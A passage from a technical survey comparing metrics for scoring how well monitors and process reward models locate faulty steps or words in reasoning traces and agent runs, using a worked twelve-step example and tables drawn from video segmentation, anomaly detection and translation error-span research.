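It also helps to count steps that are too coarse separately from steps that are too fine. When Banfi and colleagues compared their cue-word rule with GPT-5 Mini's division of 545 traces, 8.4% of the rule's steps were too coarse and fewer than 0.1% were too fine. The errors were unevenly distributed, which an average would hide. In 79.3% of the traces, at most 5% of the steps were wrong, but the rule divided a few traces badly.

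Tolerance can hide differences that affect monitors' scores. Pairing the coat problem's steps from step 2 instead of step 1 changed which monitors found the first error, and the two divisions share no boundaries. WindowDiff gives the worst possible score with a window of 1 but a perfect score with a window of 2, because every window of 2 contains exactly one boundary from each division. Boundary F1 with a tolerance of one position is 0.91. Exact boundary F1 is more useful if the division will be used to score monitors, because its value of 0 shows that the boundaries differ.

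The other use is for long faulty stretches, such as those that Fan and colleagues' propagation rule creates in agent runs. That rule defines both where a stretch starts and where it ends, so both boundaries are worth scoring. Suppose the labels mark steps 20 to 59 of a 100-step run and a monitor flags steps 22 to 57. *ProcVLM*'s 5% tolerance is five steps here, so it would accept both boundaries, which are each off by two. On the twelve-step coat problem, the same tolerance is 0.6 of a step, so it accepts only exact matches.

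*ProcVLM* also reports the average distance between matched boundaries, which would be two steps in this run. This average excludes unmatched boundaries, so it should be reported with the F1. For a monitor, reporting the start and end errors separately, with their directions, would be more informative. Here, the monitor started flagging two steps late and stopped two steps early. Overlap measures, which compare the flagged steps themselves, would show only that it missed four of the forty faulty steps.

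## Measures of overlap between flagged and faulty stretches

Missing four steps at the edges of a forty-step faulty stretch is a smaller mistake than missing four separate one-step errors, but both add four to a count of missed steps. Recent work that allows several faulty steps per run still counts steps. *CodeTracer* (2026) computes precision, recall and F1 for each run and averages them. *SCOPE* (2026) adds an F1 that pools the steps of all runs, and the share of runs in which the predicted set is exactly right. For runs with several root causes, Jiang and colleagues average precision over runs and give a run zero if the method names no step. None of these formulas depends on which steps are adjacent.

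Researchers who segment video or look for anomalies in sensor data have measures that match whole stretches. These measures differ in whether they score a monitor on covering a stretch completely, flagging it in one piece, flagging it early, or just flagging it somewhere.

### Segmental F1

Video segmentation programs label every frame with an action, such as cutting a tomato. In *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection*, Lea, Flynn and colleagues (2016) pointed out that two programs can label the same share of frames correctly even if one of them splits a single action into many pieces. They wanted a score that penalises this over-segmentation, forgives small shifts in time, and depends on the number of actions rather than how long they last.

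Their segmental F1 compares each predicted stretch with the true one by intersection over union (IoU). A prediction succeeds if its IoU is above a threshold. If several predictions succeed on the same true stretch, one counts as a hit and the rest as false alarms. Then

segmental F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + missed stretches)

According to Ding, Sener and Yao (2022), in *Temporal Action Segmentation*, the usual thresholds are 10%, 25% and 50%.

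The coat problem has two faulty stretches, steps 5 to 7 and step 10. Monitor A's single flag on step 5 has an IoU of 1/3 with the first stretch, which meets a 25% threshold but not a 50% one.

| Monitor | Segmental F1 at 50% | Segmental F1 at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.00 | 0.67 |

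At the 50% threshold, monitor B scores higher than monitor C, although C flags steps in both faulty stretches and B misses the delivery slip. C's flags on steps 5 and 7 are two separate stretches, each too short to match the faulty stretch from 5 to 7, so both count as false alarms. If C dropped its correct flag on step 7, its score would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 at this threshold and from 0.80 to 1.00 at the lower one, but its step-level F1, which counts steps individually, would fall from 0.86 to 0.67.

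This kind of penalty makes sense for video, where a stray boundary can split an action hundreds of frames long, but leaving out the middle step of a three-step stretch is enough to trigger it.

One advantage of segmental F1 for process reward models (PRMs) is that it requires only the flags. Average precision, an alternative from video detection, also requires a confidence for every predicted stretch, and the result can depend heavily on how that confidence is calculated. Lea and colleagues found that one system's score rose from 50.9 to 69.8 when they used the highest frame score as the confidence instead of the mean. The same problem would arise with a PRM's step scores.

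### When a faulty stretch is one step long

Benchmarks that label only the first error have nothing but one-step stretches, and segmental F1 then loses the tolerance that Lea and colleagues designed it to have. If a monitor flags a stretch of the right length L but places it s steps late, with s no greater than L,

IoU = (L − s) ÷ (L + s)

| Length of the faulty stretch | IoU when the flag is one step late |
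|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.95 |

When a label covers only one step, a flag on the next step doesn't overlap it, so it fails at any threshold. With a 50% threshold, a flag that is one step late counts as a match only if the stretch is at least four steps long.

A monitor can flag too many steps and still succeed at the 10% threshold. A flagged stretch of n steps that contains a one-step label has an IoU of 1/n, so the monitor can flag up to nine steps in a row. Suppose only step 5 of the coat problem carries a label. Every run of nine consecutive steps in a twelve-step trace includes step 5, so a monitor that flagged any such run would get a perfect score without reading the trace. At the 50% threshold, the monitor must flag only the labelled step, which is the same as requiring an exact match.

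Short stretches also produce overlaps that fall exactly on a threshold. If the label is step 5 and the monitor flags steps 5 and 6, the IoU is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.50, this fails under the rule used by Lea and colleagues, which requires an overlap above the threshold, but passes under a rule that requires "at least" 0.50. The difference hardly matters for stretches of thousands of frames, but with one-step labels it determines whether a monitor can flag one extra step and still be counted as correct.

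### The edit score

The edit score ignores duration altogether. It lists the stretches in order, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the predicted list into the true one, and computes

edit score = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer list

For a cooking video, this measure tests whether a program has the recipe's steps in the right order. Ding and colleagues note that it doesn't require the frames to match exactly.

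The coat problem's list is sound, faulty, sound, faulty, sound. Monitors A and B each produce sound, faulty, sound, which needs two insertions to match, so both score 0.60. Monitor C's list has seven entries and needs two deletions, so it scores 0.71. Monitor D produces only sound, faulty, which needs three insertions, so it scores 0.40.

A monitor that flags only steps 2 and 4 gets a perfect 1 because its list of stretches matches, even though both steps are correct and it has missed every faulty one. With only two labels, sound and faulty stretches always alternate, so the list records only the number of stretches and whether the first step is flagged. The score therefore loses the information about order that makes it useful in video.

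If monitors also named the kind of error, the reference list could read "sound, false rule, sound, arithmetic slip, sound". A monitor would then have to name the right errors in the right order, but the monitor could still put them anywhere in the trace.

### Point adjustment

In anomaly detection, an operator watching a web service wants an alert while something is wrong but doesn't much care which minutes the alert covers. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018) turned this preference into a scoring rule, now called point adjustment. If a detector flags any point in a true anomaly, the scorer treats the whole anomaly as flagged, then computes precision and recall over points as usual.

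The original example has ten points and two three-point anomalies. The detector flags two points of the first anomaly, none of the second, and two normal points. Adjustment raises its precision from 0.5 to 0.6 and its recall from 0.33 to 0.5. The rule applied only if the alert was not too late, and the paper reported the average delay separately.

The effect is far larger on long anomalies. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) shows a series on which adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. The same would happen with long faulty stretches in agent runs. Suppose the labels mark steps 20 to 59 of a 100-step run and a monitor flags five steps at random. There is a 93% chance that at least one lands in the stretch. If two do, the monitor's F1 over steps is 0.09 before adjustment and 0.96 after it.

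Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, attribute the inflation to precision. One alert inside the anomaly may well justify a recall of 1, because the operator will find the rest. But if the detector also raised one false alert, half its alerts were wrong, and adjustment hides this by counting every point of the anomaly as a correct alert. Sørbø and Ruocco also note that the anomalies in the original paper were much shorter than those in some datasets that later papers scored the same way.

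Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. They proposed adjusting a stretch only if the detector had flagged at least K% of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) repeated the test on synthetic data, where random scores reached an F1 of about 0.90 with plain adjustment, 0.28 with K at 20% and 0.18 with K at 50%. Plain adjustment is still in use, for example in *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which reports it alongside a score that averages over all values of K.

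Sørbø and Ruocco recommend another fix, the composite F1, which is the harmonic mean of ordinary precision over points and the share of anomalies that contain at least one flag. The table compares it with point adjustment on the coat problem.

| Monitor | Step-level F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
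| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Flags every step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both adjusted scores stop penalising A for leaving steps 6 and 7 unflagged, and neither penalises C for the gap in its flags. That suits a reviewer who will read on from the flag. However, point adjustment gives A a score of 0.86 even though A found only one of the two errors, because the percentage rule counts three of the four faulty steps as flagged. The composite score counts each error once, so A's recall is 0.5.

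Composite F1 has a weakness when stretches differ greatly in length. A monitor that flags every step of a forty-step faulty stretch can wrongly flag four single steps elsewhere and still have a precision of 40/44, or 0.91. If the run contains other errors, the monitor can make a few guesses at where they are with little loss of precision.

### Range-based precision and recall

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, made the competing preferences into separate terms that the user can set. The recall for one true stretch is

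recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × fragmentation factor × overlap

- Existence is 1 if the detector flagged any point in the stretch, and 0 otherwise. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this matters.
- Overlap is the share of the stretch that the detector flagged. A position weight can make some points count for more than others.
- The fragmentation factor is 1 if at most one flagged stretch overlaps the true one. If x of them do, a typical choice is 1/x.

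The final recall is the average over all true stretches. Precision is calculated the same way with the roles reversed, averaging over flagged stretches, but it has no existence term.

Tatbul and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the front of a stretch when an early response is critical, as in cancer detection. They suggest giving more weight to the back when the response is irreversible, as in firing a missile, so that a detector scores higher by waiting until it is certain. For a reasoning trace, front weighting fits a system that discards everything after the flagged step, since a late flag would leave the original mistake in place.

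In the table, flat weighting gives all steps equal weight, while front weighting gives steps 5, 6 and 7 weights of 3, 2 and 1. Both use α = 0 and a fragmentation factor of 1/x. The existence column uses α = 1.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall, flat | Recall, front | Recall, existence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
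| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flags every step | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under flat weighting, B's recall is twice A's because B covers two faulty steps instead of one. Front weighting makes the two recalls equal, since step 5 alone then counts as much as steps 6 and 7 together. D's precision is low because only four of its nine flagged steps are faulty, and the fragmentation factor halves the result because one flagged stretch covers two separate errors.

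C covers two thirds of the first stretch, but in two pieces, so the factor halves its recall there to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A gets the same recall for flagging step 5 alone. With front weighting, A gets 1/2 for that stretch and C still gets 1/3, so C scores lower than A because it also flagged step 7, although both of its flags are right.

Because users choose these settings, two papers can both report "range-based recall" but measure different things. A benchmark that adopted the measure would need to fix and publish α, the position weights and the fragmentation factor.

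Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, found a more serious problem with averaging precision over flagged stretches. Their adversary needs to know only one easy anomaly. It flags every other point inside that anomaly, which creates many tiny stretches with perfect precision, and then flags everything outside the anomaly. The few enormous wrong stretches this adds barely affect the average. With k tiny stretches, precision is at least k/(k + 2).

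On four datasets, this adversary had a range-based F1 of 0.85 to 0.99, while the best real detectors scored between 0.24 and 0.46. A 1/x factor would lower its recall on the one easy anomaly but leave its perfect recall on all the others. So the trick works much better on a long run with many errors than on a trace with only one. A monitor that flickers on and off within one obvious error will inflate its precision in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

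### Affiliation precision and recall

Huet and colleagues proposed their own measure, which uses distance in place of overlap and therefore gives credit for near misses. It has no parameters and works in three stages:

1. Assign every point to the nearest true anomaly, which divides the series into one zone per anomaly. In the coat problem, steps 1 to 8 belong to the percentage rule and steps 9 to 12 to the delivery slip.
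2. Within each zone, measure the distance from each flagged point to the anomaly, for precision, and from each anomalous point to the nearest flag, for recall.
3. Replace each distance with the probability that a point chosen at random in the zone would have done no better.

Precision and recall average these probabilities within each zone and then across zones. A zone with no flags has a recall of 0 and doesn't count towards precision. A monitor that flags a whole zone has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2 + p²/2, where p is the faulty share of the zone. Scores near one half therefore mean that the flags carry no information about where the error is.

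| Monitor | Affiliation precision | Affiliation recall | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Flags every step | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Flags 2 and 4 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Affiliation barely penalizes the gap in C's flags, since step 6 is right next to two flagged steps. The monitor that flags steps 2 and 4 had a perfect edit score but now comes last. However, a monitor that flags every step scores 0.71, higher than A or B, which flag only faulty steps. Its failure to locate the fault is clear from the precision column but not from the combined score.

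The measure can also reward a wrong flag. If A flagged step 11 as well, which is a correct subtraction just after the delivery slip, its combined score would rise from 0.59 to 0.77. This is defensible, because a reviewer at step 11 would see the £140 and might check it. But a monitor that is unsure whether a second error exists can raise its score by guessing.

Affiliation penalizes a misplaced flag less when the zone is larger. The delivery slip has a zone of four steps, and a flag one step late has a precision of 0.50, no better than chance. In a 100-step run whose only error is at step 50, a flag ten steps late has a precision of 0.80. This relative scale is reasonable for comparing a monitor with guessing, but it is a poor guide to how much a reviewer would have to read.

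Lyu measured this leniency on 250 long series with one anomaly each. A random score had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.009 for range-based F1. Shifting a correct detection by four times the anomaly's length hardly lowered its affiliation score.

A single random attempt reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors on only 11% of the series under affiliation and 1% under range-based F1. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts on each series, those shares rose to 98% and 6%. Under point adjustment, the rule that affiliation was meant to improve on, the share was about 76%. Anyone who tries many prompts or thresholds for a monitor and reports only the best result risks inflating the score in the same way, so the number of attempts belongs next to the score.

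### Nine properties and 37 measures

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, asked which measures behave as users would want. They wrote down nine properties, each comparing two predictions that differ in one respect. In terms of monitors and traces, these are:

1. Flagging an error somewhere beats not flagging it.
2. A second, separate flag later in the same error lowers the score.
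3. Lengthening a false alarm lowers the score.
4. Raising more separate false alarms lowers the score.
5. The position of a false alarm within a sound stretch makes no difference.
6. A single false alarm outweighs any improvement in how fully the monitor covers an error it has already flagged.
7. Covering more of an error raises the score, if the number of separate flags doesn't grow.
8. An earlier first flag raises the score.
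9. Moving a correct flag earlier within the error raises the score.

They proved that none of 37 existing measures has all nine. The table gives their results for the measures discussed here.

| Measure | Properties it has |
|---|---|
| Step-level F1 | 1, 5, 7 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Composite F1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Range-based precision | none |
| Range-based recall | 1, 5, 7, 9 |
| Range-based F1 | 7 |
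| Affiliation F1 | none |

The table makes the measures look worse than they usually are, because a measure loses a property after one counterexample. Step-level F1, for example, lacks the third property only because a monitor that has flagged no faulty steps already scores zero, so lengthening a false alarm can't lower its score. For any other monitor, lengthening a false alarm always lowers the score. Segmental F1, which is not among the 37, lacks the first property in a way that matters more. At the 50% threshold, it gives monitor A the same score on the coat problem as a monitor that flags nothing.

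Some of the properties are also open to dispute. The fifth follows from Wagner and colleagues' assumption that the labels are correct. If annotators often disagree by a step or two, a false alarm right beside the labelled stretch is better than one far away, and a metric should violate the property, as affiliation does. Wagner and colleagues also assume that every alarm takes effort to investigate, which is the basis for the second and sixth properties.

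Their own measure, LARM, satisfies all nine. It gives credit for each error found, halves that credit with every extra fragment, and subtracts at least 2 for each false alarm. On the coat problem, with the default settings and positions counted from the start of each stretch, C scores 0.58, A 0.38 and B 0.34. D scores −6.16, because its one long flag extends into three sound stretches and counts as three false alarms. A monitor that flags nothing scores 0, so it ranks above D, even though D flags every faulty step.

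That ranking might suit a chemical plant where each alarm stops production, but it makes less sense for someone reading a twelve-step solution. Wagner and colleagues recognise that the sixth property won't fit every application, and offer a second version, ALARM, with a setting that controls how many false alarms one detected anomaly can offset.

### Fragments and the reviewer

Whether a monitor should lose credit for flagging one error in several pieces depends on what the reviewer does with each piece. The argument behind point adjustment implies that it shouldn't, since one alert is enough to start an investigation. Wagner and colleagues reply that a reviewer doesn't have the labels, so two separate alerts could be two problems and the reviewer has to look into both.

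Both arguments depend on how far apart the flags are. A reviewer who opens the coat problem at step 5 will read steps 6 and 7 anyway, so C's second flag adds a few seconds at most. The 1/x factor halves C's recall for that, which is out of proportion. But if a monitor flagged a forty-step faulty stretch of an agent run as ten separate pieces, with long tool outputs between them, the reviewer could spend a lot of time discovering that all ten had the same cause.

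A gap between flags can also mislead. Under Fan and colleagues' propagation rule, a faulty stretch lasts until the mistake stops affecting the agent's work, so a monitor that stops flagging halfway through wrongly implies that the agent has recovered. If the labels mark only steps that contain their own mistakes, a gap just means that the monitor missed a step.

One alert is not always enough either. Sørbø and Ruocco cite the objection that an operator may fail to find a subtle anomaly that lasts much longer than the alert. The three steps about the percentage rule are not subtle in that way, because each states, defends or applies the false claim. But in a long propagated stretch, most steps reason correctly from a bad result, and a reviewer who checks a flag on one of those may notice nothing wrong. Point adjustment and the existence term would both count that flag as a full success.

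For a reviewer, a few plain counts are easier to interpret than any of the combined scores:

| Monitor | Errors with at least one flag | Separate alerts | Steps flagged | Delay at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 step |
| C | 2 of 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| D | 2 of 2 | 1 | 9 | none |

C finds both errors, and raising one more alert than there are errors is a minor drawback. D raises only one alert, so range-based recall deducts nothing for fragments. But a reviewer who opened that alert and decided that the false percentage rule at step 5 explained it would have no reason to check step 10.

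## Scores that do not depend on how the trace is cut

The measures so far mostly count steps, so they can change when someone divides the same solution differently. For example, merging the coat problem's twelve steps into six pairs raised monitor C's F1 from 0.86 to 1.00. A score meant for comparisons across benchmarks should stay the same when the step boundaries move but the text, the faulty words and the flagged words do not change.

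A measure can be independent of how the trace is cut even if the monitor behaves differently under different divisions. A PRM that gives one score per step will flag more text when the steps are longer, and a good measure should reflect the extra correct text it flags.

### Marking words instead of steps

The simplest way to make scores independent of how the trace is cut is to attach labels and flags to characters or words. Machine translation researchers already do this when they evaluate translations. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a common annotation scheme, an expert marks the stretch of text that contains each error and gives the error a category and a severity. For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024), annotators read nearly 18,000 responses that language models had written from supplied documents, and marked as a hallucination every stretch that contradicted the documents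 or had no support in them.

Precision and recall then count words:

word recall = faulty words that the monitor flags ÷ all faulty words

Suppose step 7 of the coat problem had 100 words and every other step had 20. The faulty steps would contain 160 of the solution's 320 words.

| Monitor | Recall, steps | Recall, words | F1, steps | F1, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
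| B (flags 6, 7) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Flags only the longest step | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The word columns stay the same wherever the step boundaries fall, but long steps now dominate them. Step 7 holds five eighths of the faulty words, so monitor A's recall halves even though it still finds the step that introduced the false rule. A program that flags the longest step without reading anything gets a higher F1 than A or D.

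Scoring by tokens instead of characters still gives a long passage more weight than a short one. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) converts RAGTruth's character labels to tokens so that word length doesn't affect the scores, but the number of words still does. Weighting by length can be what the user wants. Wang and colleagues weighted each line of their tutoring transcripts by how long it lasted because they wanted to know how tutors spent their time. But in a reasoning trace, a wordy explanation of a mistake doesn't make the mistake more serious.

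### Giving each error the same weight

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, make the same objection to counting characters in translations. Under MQM, each marked span is one error, and its severity has nothing to do with its length. They propose a measure called "match with partial overlap and partial credit" (MPP), which pairs each flagged span with at most one labelled span and then averages over spans:

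precision = Σ (overlap ÷ length of the flagged span) ÷ number of flagged spans

recall = Σ (overlap ÷ length of the labelled span) ÷ number of labelled spans

The sums run over the matched pairs, and the scorer picks the pairing with the highest F1. The coat problem has two labelled spans, steps 5 to 7 (140 words) and step 10 (20 words). Monitor B covers 120 words of the longer span and none of the shorter one, so its recall is (120/140 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.43. The F1 scores are 0.13 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.52 for D. D's recall is 0.50 because its single flag covers both errors but can match only one.

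Step boundaries can still affect this score if the scorer treats each flagged step as a separate span. B's flags on steps 6 and 7 would then be two spans, only one of which could match, and its F1 would fall to 0.42. Joining adjacent flags prevents this but would also merge two unrelated mistakes in neighbouring sentences. The labels and the monitor's output should therefore record which words belong to which error, as MQM annotations do.

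Perrella and colleagues compared the measures by ranking 13 automatic evaluators on translations from a 2025 shared task. Some of the evaluators were entries in the task, and the researchers ran others themselves. XCOMET-XL ranked twelfth under exact matching, sixth when any overlap counted as a match, eighth under MPP, and third under the task's own character-based measure.

To find out which measures could be trusted, they deliberately made evaluators worse. When they widened every flagged span, scores fell under exact matching and MPP but rose under any-overlap matching, which therefore rewards flags that are too wide. When they deleted some flags at random, scores fell if they pooled the spans from all translations, but rose if they computed F1 for each translation and averaged the results. The average rose because many translations contain no errors, and an evaluator gets a perfect 1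 on each of those if it flags nothing.

Averaging over traces would carry the same risk for monitors when many traces are sound. It can also hide how bad a false alarm is. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that its character-level F1 is zero whenever nothing overlaps, whether the evaluator wrongly marked one character or a long passage.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, still use any-overlap matching as their main measure. They want to know whether an evaluator found the error, and they consider partial credit too sensitive to where a span begins and ends. The choice affected their own results. They compared two versions of one evaluator, built on Claude and on Gemini:

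| How spans match | F1, Claude version | F1, Gemini version |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| Partial credit (MPP) | 36.8 | 39.6 |
| A language model decides | 54.1 | 51.7 |

The Gemini version leads under both overlap-based rules but trails when GPT-5.4 judges which spans describe the same error. All three rules ignore step boundaries, so using a rule that ignores them isn't enough to determine which monitor is better.

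Any-overlap matching would be riskier for reasoning traces than for translations, because a monitor could flag whole paragraphs to make sure it overlaps the error. MPP is the safer default. WMT (2026), the machine translation conference, chose MPP as the main measure for its error-span task, where a minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one.

### Agreement on words

People often disagree about which words are wrong. Niu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Agreement is lower on translations. Perrella and colleagues used MPP to score one set of human MQM annotations against another, and F1 ranged from 27.5 to 43.6 across four test sets. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found a character-level F1 of 0.31 to 0.35 between professional translators working independently.

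Unclear span edges explain only part of the disagreement between annotators. Popov and colleagues scored one expert against two others and got an F1 of 45.5, even though a single shared character counted as a match. The experts must often have marked different errors, or divided the same problem into a different number of errors. They differ partly because annotators overlook errors. When Riley and colleagues had translators review their own annotations, the translators deleted about 10% of the errors they had marked and added 30% to 41% more.

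Agreement may be better on reasoning traces than on translations, because translations contain many small faults of style. Experts in Popov and colleagues' data marked more than five errors per passage, whereas a mathematics solution often has one or two.

Two people who find the same mistake can mark different words. In one of RAGTruth's examples, the source says that 3D ultrasound scans are best done between 20 and 32 weeks and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked all eleven of those words. Two detectors could both find this contradiction without marking any of the same words. One that marked only "20 and 32" would get a word-level F1 of 0.43, and one that marked only "for the best pictures" would get 0.53.

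Some monitors already return the text that word-level scoring needs. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues ask each language model on the jury to quote evidence for every defect it reports, but they score only the step numbers. A program could find the quotations in the trace and treat them as flags, though they may need trimming first. In the paper's example, the first quoted sentence makes a false claim about the roots of a polynomial, and the next two only build on it. Someone would also have to label the faulty words, because the paper's benchmarks label steps or sections.

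### Accepting a finer cut

Image segmentation researchers faced a similar problem, since two people can see the same objects in a photograph but outline them in different detail. One may outline two puppies together, while another outlines each puppy separately. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, wanted a measure that would not count this difference as a disagreement.

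Take two divisions of the same material, S₁ and S₂, and let R₁(i) and R₂(i) be the regions that contain element i in each. The elements are pixels in an image and can be words in a trace. The local error is the share of R₁(i) that lies outside R₂(i):

E(S₁, S₂, i) = |R₁(i) \ R₂(i)| ÷ |R₁(i)|

It is zero when R₁(i) lies wholly inside R₂(i), so a finer division in S₁ costs nothing. Martin and colleagues combine the local errors over all n elements in two ways:

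global consistency error = (1/n) × min{ Σ E(S₁, S₂, i), Σ E(S₂, S₁, i) }

local consistency error = (1/n) × Σ min{ E(S₁, S₂, i), E(S₂, S₁, i) }

Extra detail adds nothing to the global error only if the same division is the finer one throughout. It also adds nothing to the local error when S₁ is finer in some places and S₂ in others, so the local error is never larger than the global error. On 50 photographs that ten people had divided into regions, the global error averaged 0.11 between two people's versions of the same image and 0.39 between versions of different images. The 0.11 average is encouraging because versions of one image could differ by a factor of ten in their number of regions.

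The global error, applied to words, separates harmless differences between step divisions from real conflicts. Joining the coat problem's twelve steps in pairs, starting from either step 1 or step 2, gives an error of 0 against the original steps, because each pairing only merges whole steps. The two pairings have an error of 0.35 against each other, because each has boundaries inside the other's pairs. WindowDiff with a window of 2 had treated the two pairings as identical.

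But two useless divisions also get a perfect score. One puts everything in a single region, which contains every region of any other division. The other puts each element in its own region, which fits inside a region of any other division. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only divisions with about the same number of regions, and they set the number of regions for the algorithm they tested.

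This makes the measure unsuitable for ranking monitors. If a monitor's regions are its flagged and unflagged stretches, a monitor that flags nothing has a single region and an error of 0, while Monitor A, which flags the first false step, has an error of 0.11.

### Reporting splits and merges separately

Variation of information, a distance between two divisions, counts extra detail as a difference but can be separated into two parts. One part measures how far a division splits the regions of the reference, and the other how far it merges them. Let R be the reference and M the other division. For each region r of R, let p(r) be its share of all the words, and let q(m|r) be the share of r's words that fall in region m of M. Then

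splitting = H(M | R) = −Σ p(r) Σ q(m|r) log₂ q(m|r)

merging = H(R | M), the same formula with R and M exchanged

variation of information = splitting + merging

Both parts are conditional entropies, measured in bits. Splitting is the uncertainty about a word's region in M once its region in R is known. If M cuts a region of R into equal halves, that uncertainty is one bit for every word in the region.

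Suppose we score only the first four steps of the coat problem, with 20 words each. The reference joins steps 1 and 2 and leaves steps 3 and 4 separate, while another annotator joins steps 3 and 4 and leaves steps 1 and 2 separate. Steps 1 and 2 contain half the words, and the annotator splits them into two equal parts, so splitting is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Merging is also 0.5 bits, because the annotator joins two equal parts that contain the other half of the words. The table also gives the degenerate cases.

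| Division compared with the reference | Global error | Local error | Splitting | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2, then 3 and 4 joined | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four steps joined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Every word separate | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |

The last two divisions score perfectly on the consistency errors, but the entropies show what is wrong with each. This helps in choosing a rule for dividing traces into steps, because steps that are too coarse and steps that are too fine cause different problems. Adding the two entropies together would lose that information.

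The next table applies the entropies to the flagged and unflagged stretches of the whole coat solution, with step 7 again at 100 words.

| Monitor | Splitting | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0.26 | 1.16 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.20 | 1.53 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 2.02 |

C's only fault here is that it breaks up the first error, while D combines separate errors with the sound text around them. The silent monitor no longer looks perfect. But the entropies don't depend on which regions the monitor flagged, so a monitor that flagged all the sound text and none of the errors would score 0 on both. They can describe how a monitor breaks up or combines errors, but only word-level precision and recall measure whether it flagged the right text.

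### Labels made under one cut

Scores that count words still depend on step boundaries if annotators originally labelled steps. In step 10 of the coat problem, "Delivery costs 30 × £4 = £140", only the last figure is wrong, but a step label converted to words marks the whole sentence. If the annotator had been given steps 9 and 10 as one step, the converted label would also cover the correct sum in step 9. To avoid this, annotators would have to mark words in undivided text.

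The layout may also affect which errors annotators notice. Popov and colleagues had annotators without translation training mark errors in translations shown side by side and in translations shown one at a time. Their F1 against the experts' annotations was 42.8 with the side-by-side layout and 37.7 with the other. The experts had also seen the translations side by side, which may account for some of the difference.

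Existing marks can also sway annotators. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in translations, and reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Step boundaries are a weaker hint than error marks, so this is only indirect evidence that boundaries would affect labels. A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same trace, divided into steps differently, and compare the words they marked.

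### Errors with no words to mark

An omission, such as a missing delivery cost in the coat problem, leaves no faulty words to mark. Participants in WMT's task face the same difficulty because they mark only the translation, so a separate field records whether something is missing and whether the omission is minor or major.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes another solution, from grammatical error correction, in which a zero-length span marks where text is missing. Such a span adds nothing to a count of faulty characters, and MPP would always count it as missed because a match requires at least one shared character. The scorer therefore needs a separate rule for it. Grammar usually restricts where a missing word can go, but a missing step of reasoning often has several possible places. A separate field like WMT's requires no position, but it gives credit for noticing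 the omission rather than locating it.

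## Whether better localization makes oversight more useful

A better localization score matters in practice only if acting on the location improves the result. How well the score predicts that improvement depends on whether someone uses the location to choose among solutions, train a model, repair a failed run or review one.

### Choosing among solutions

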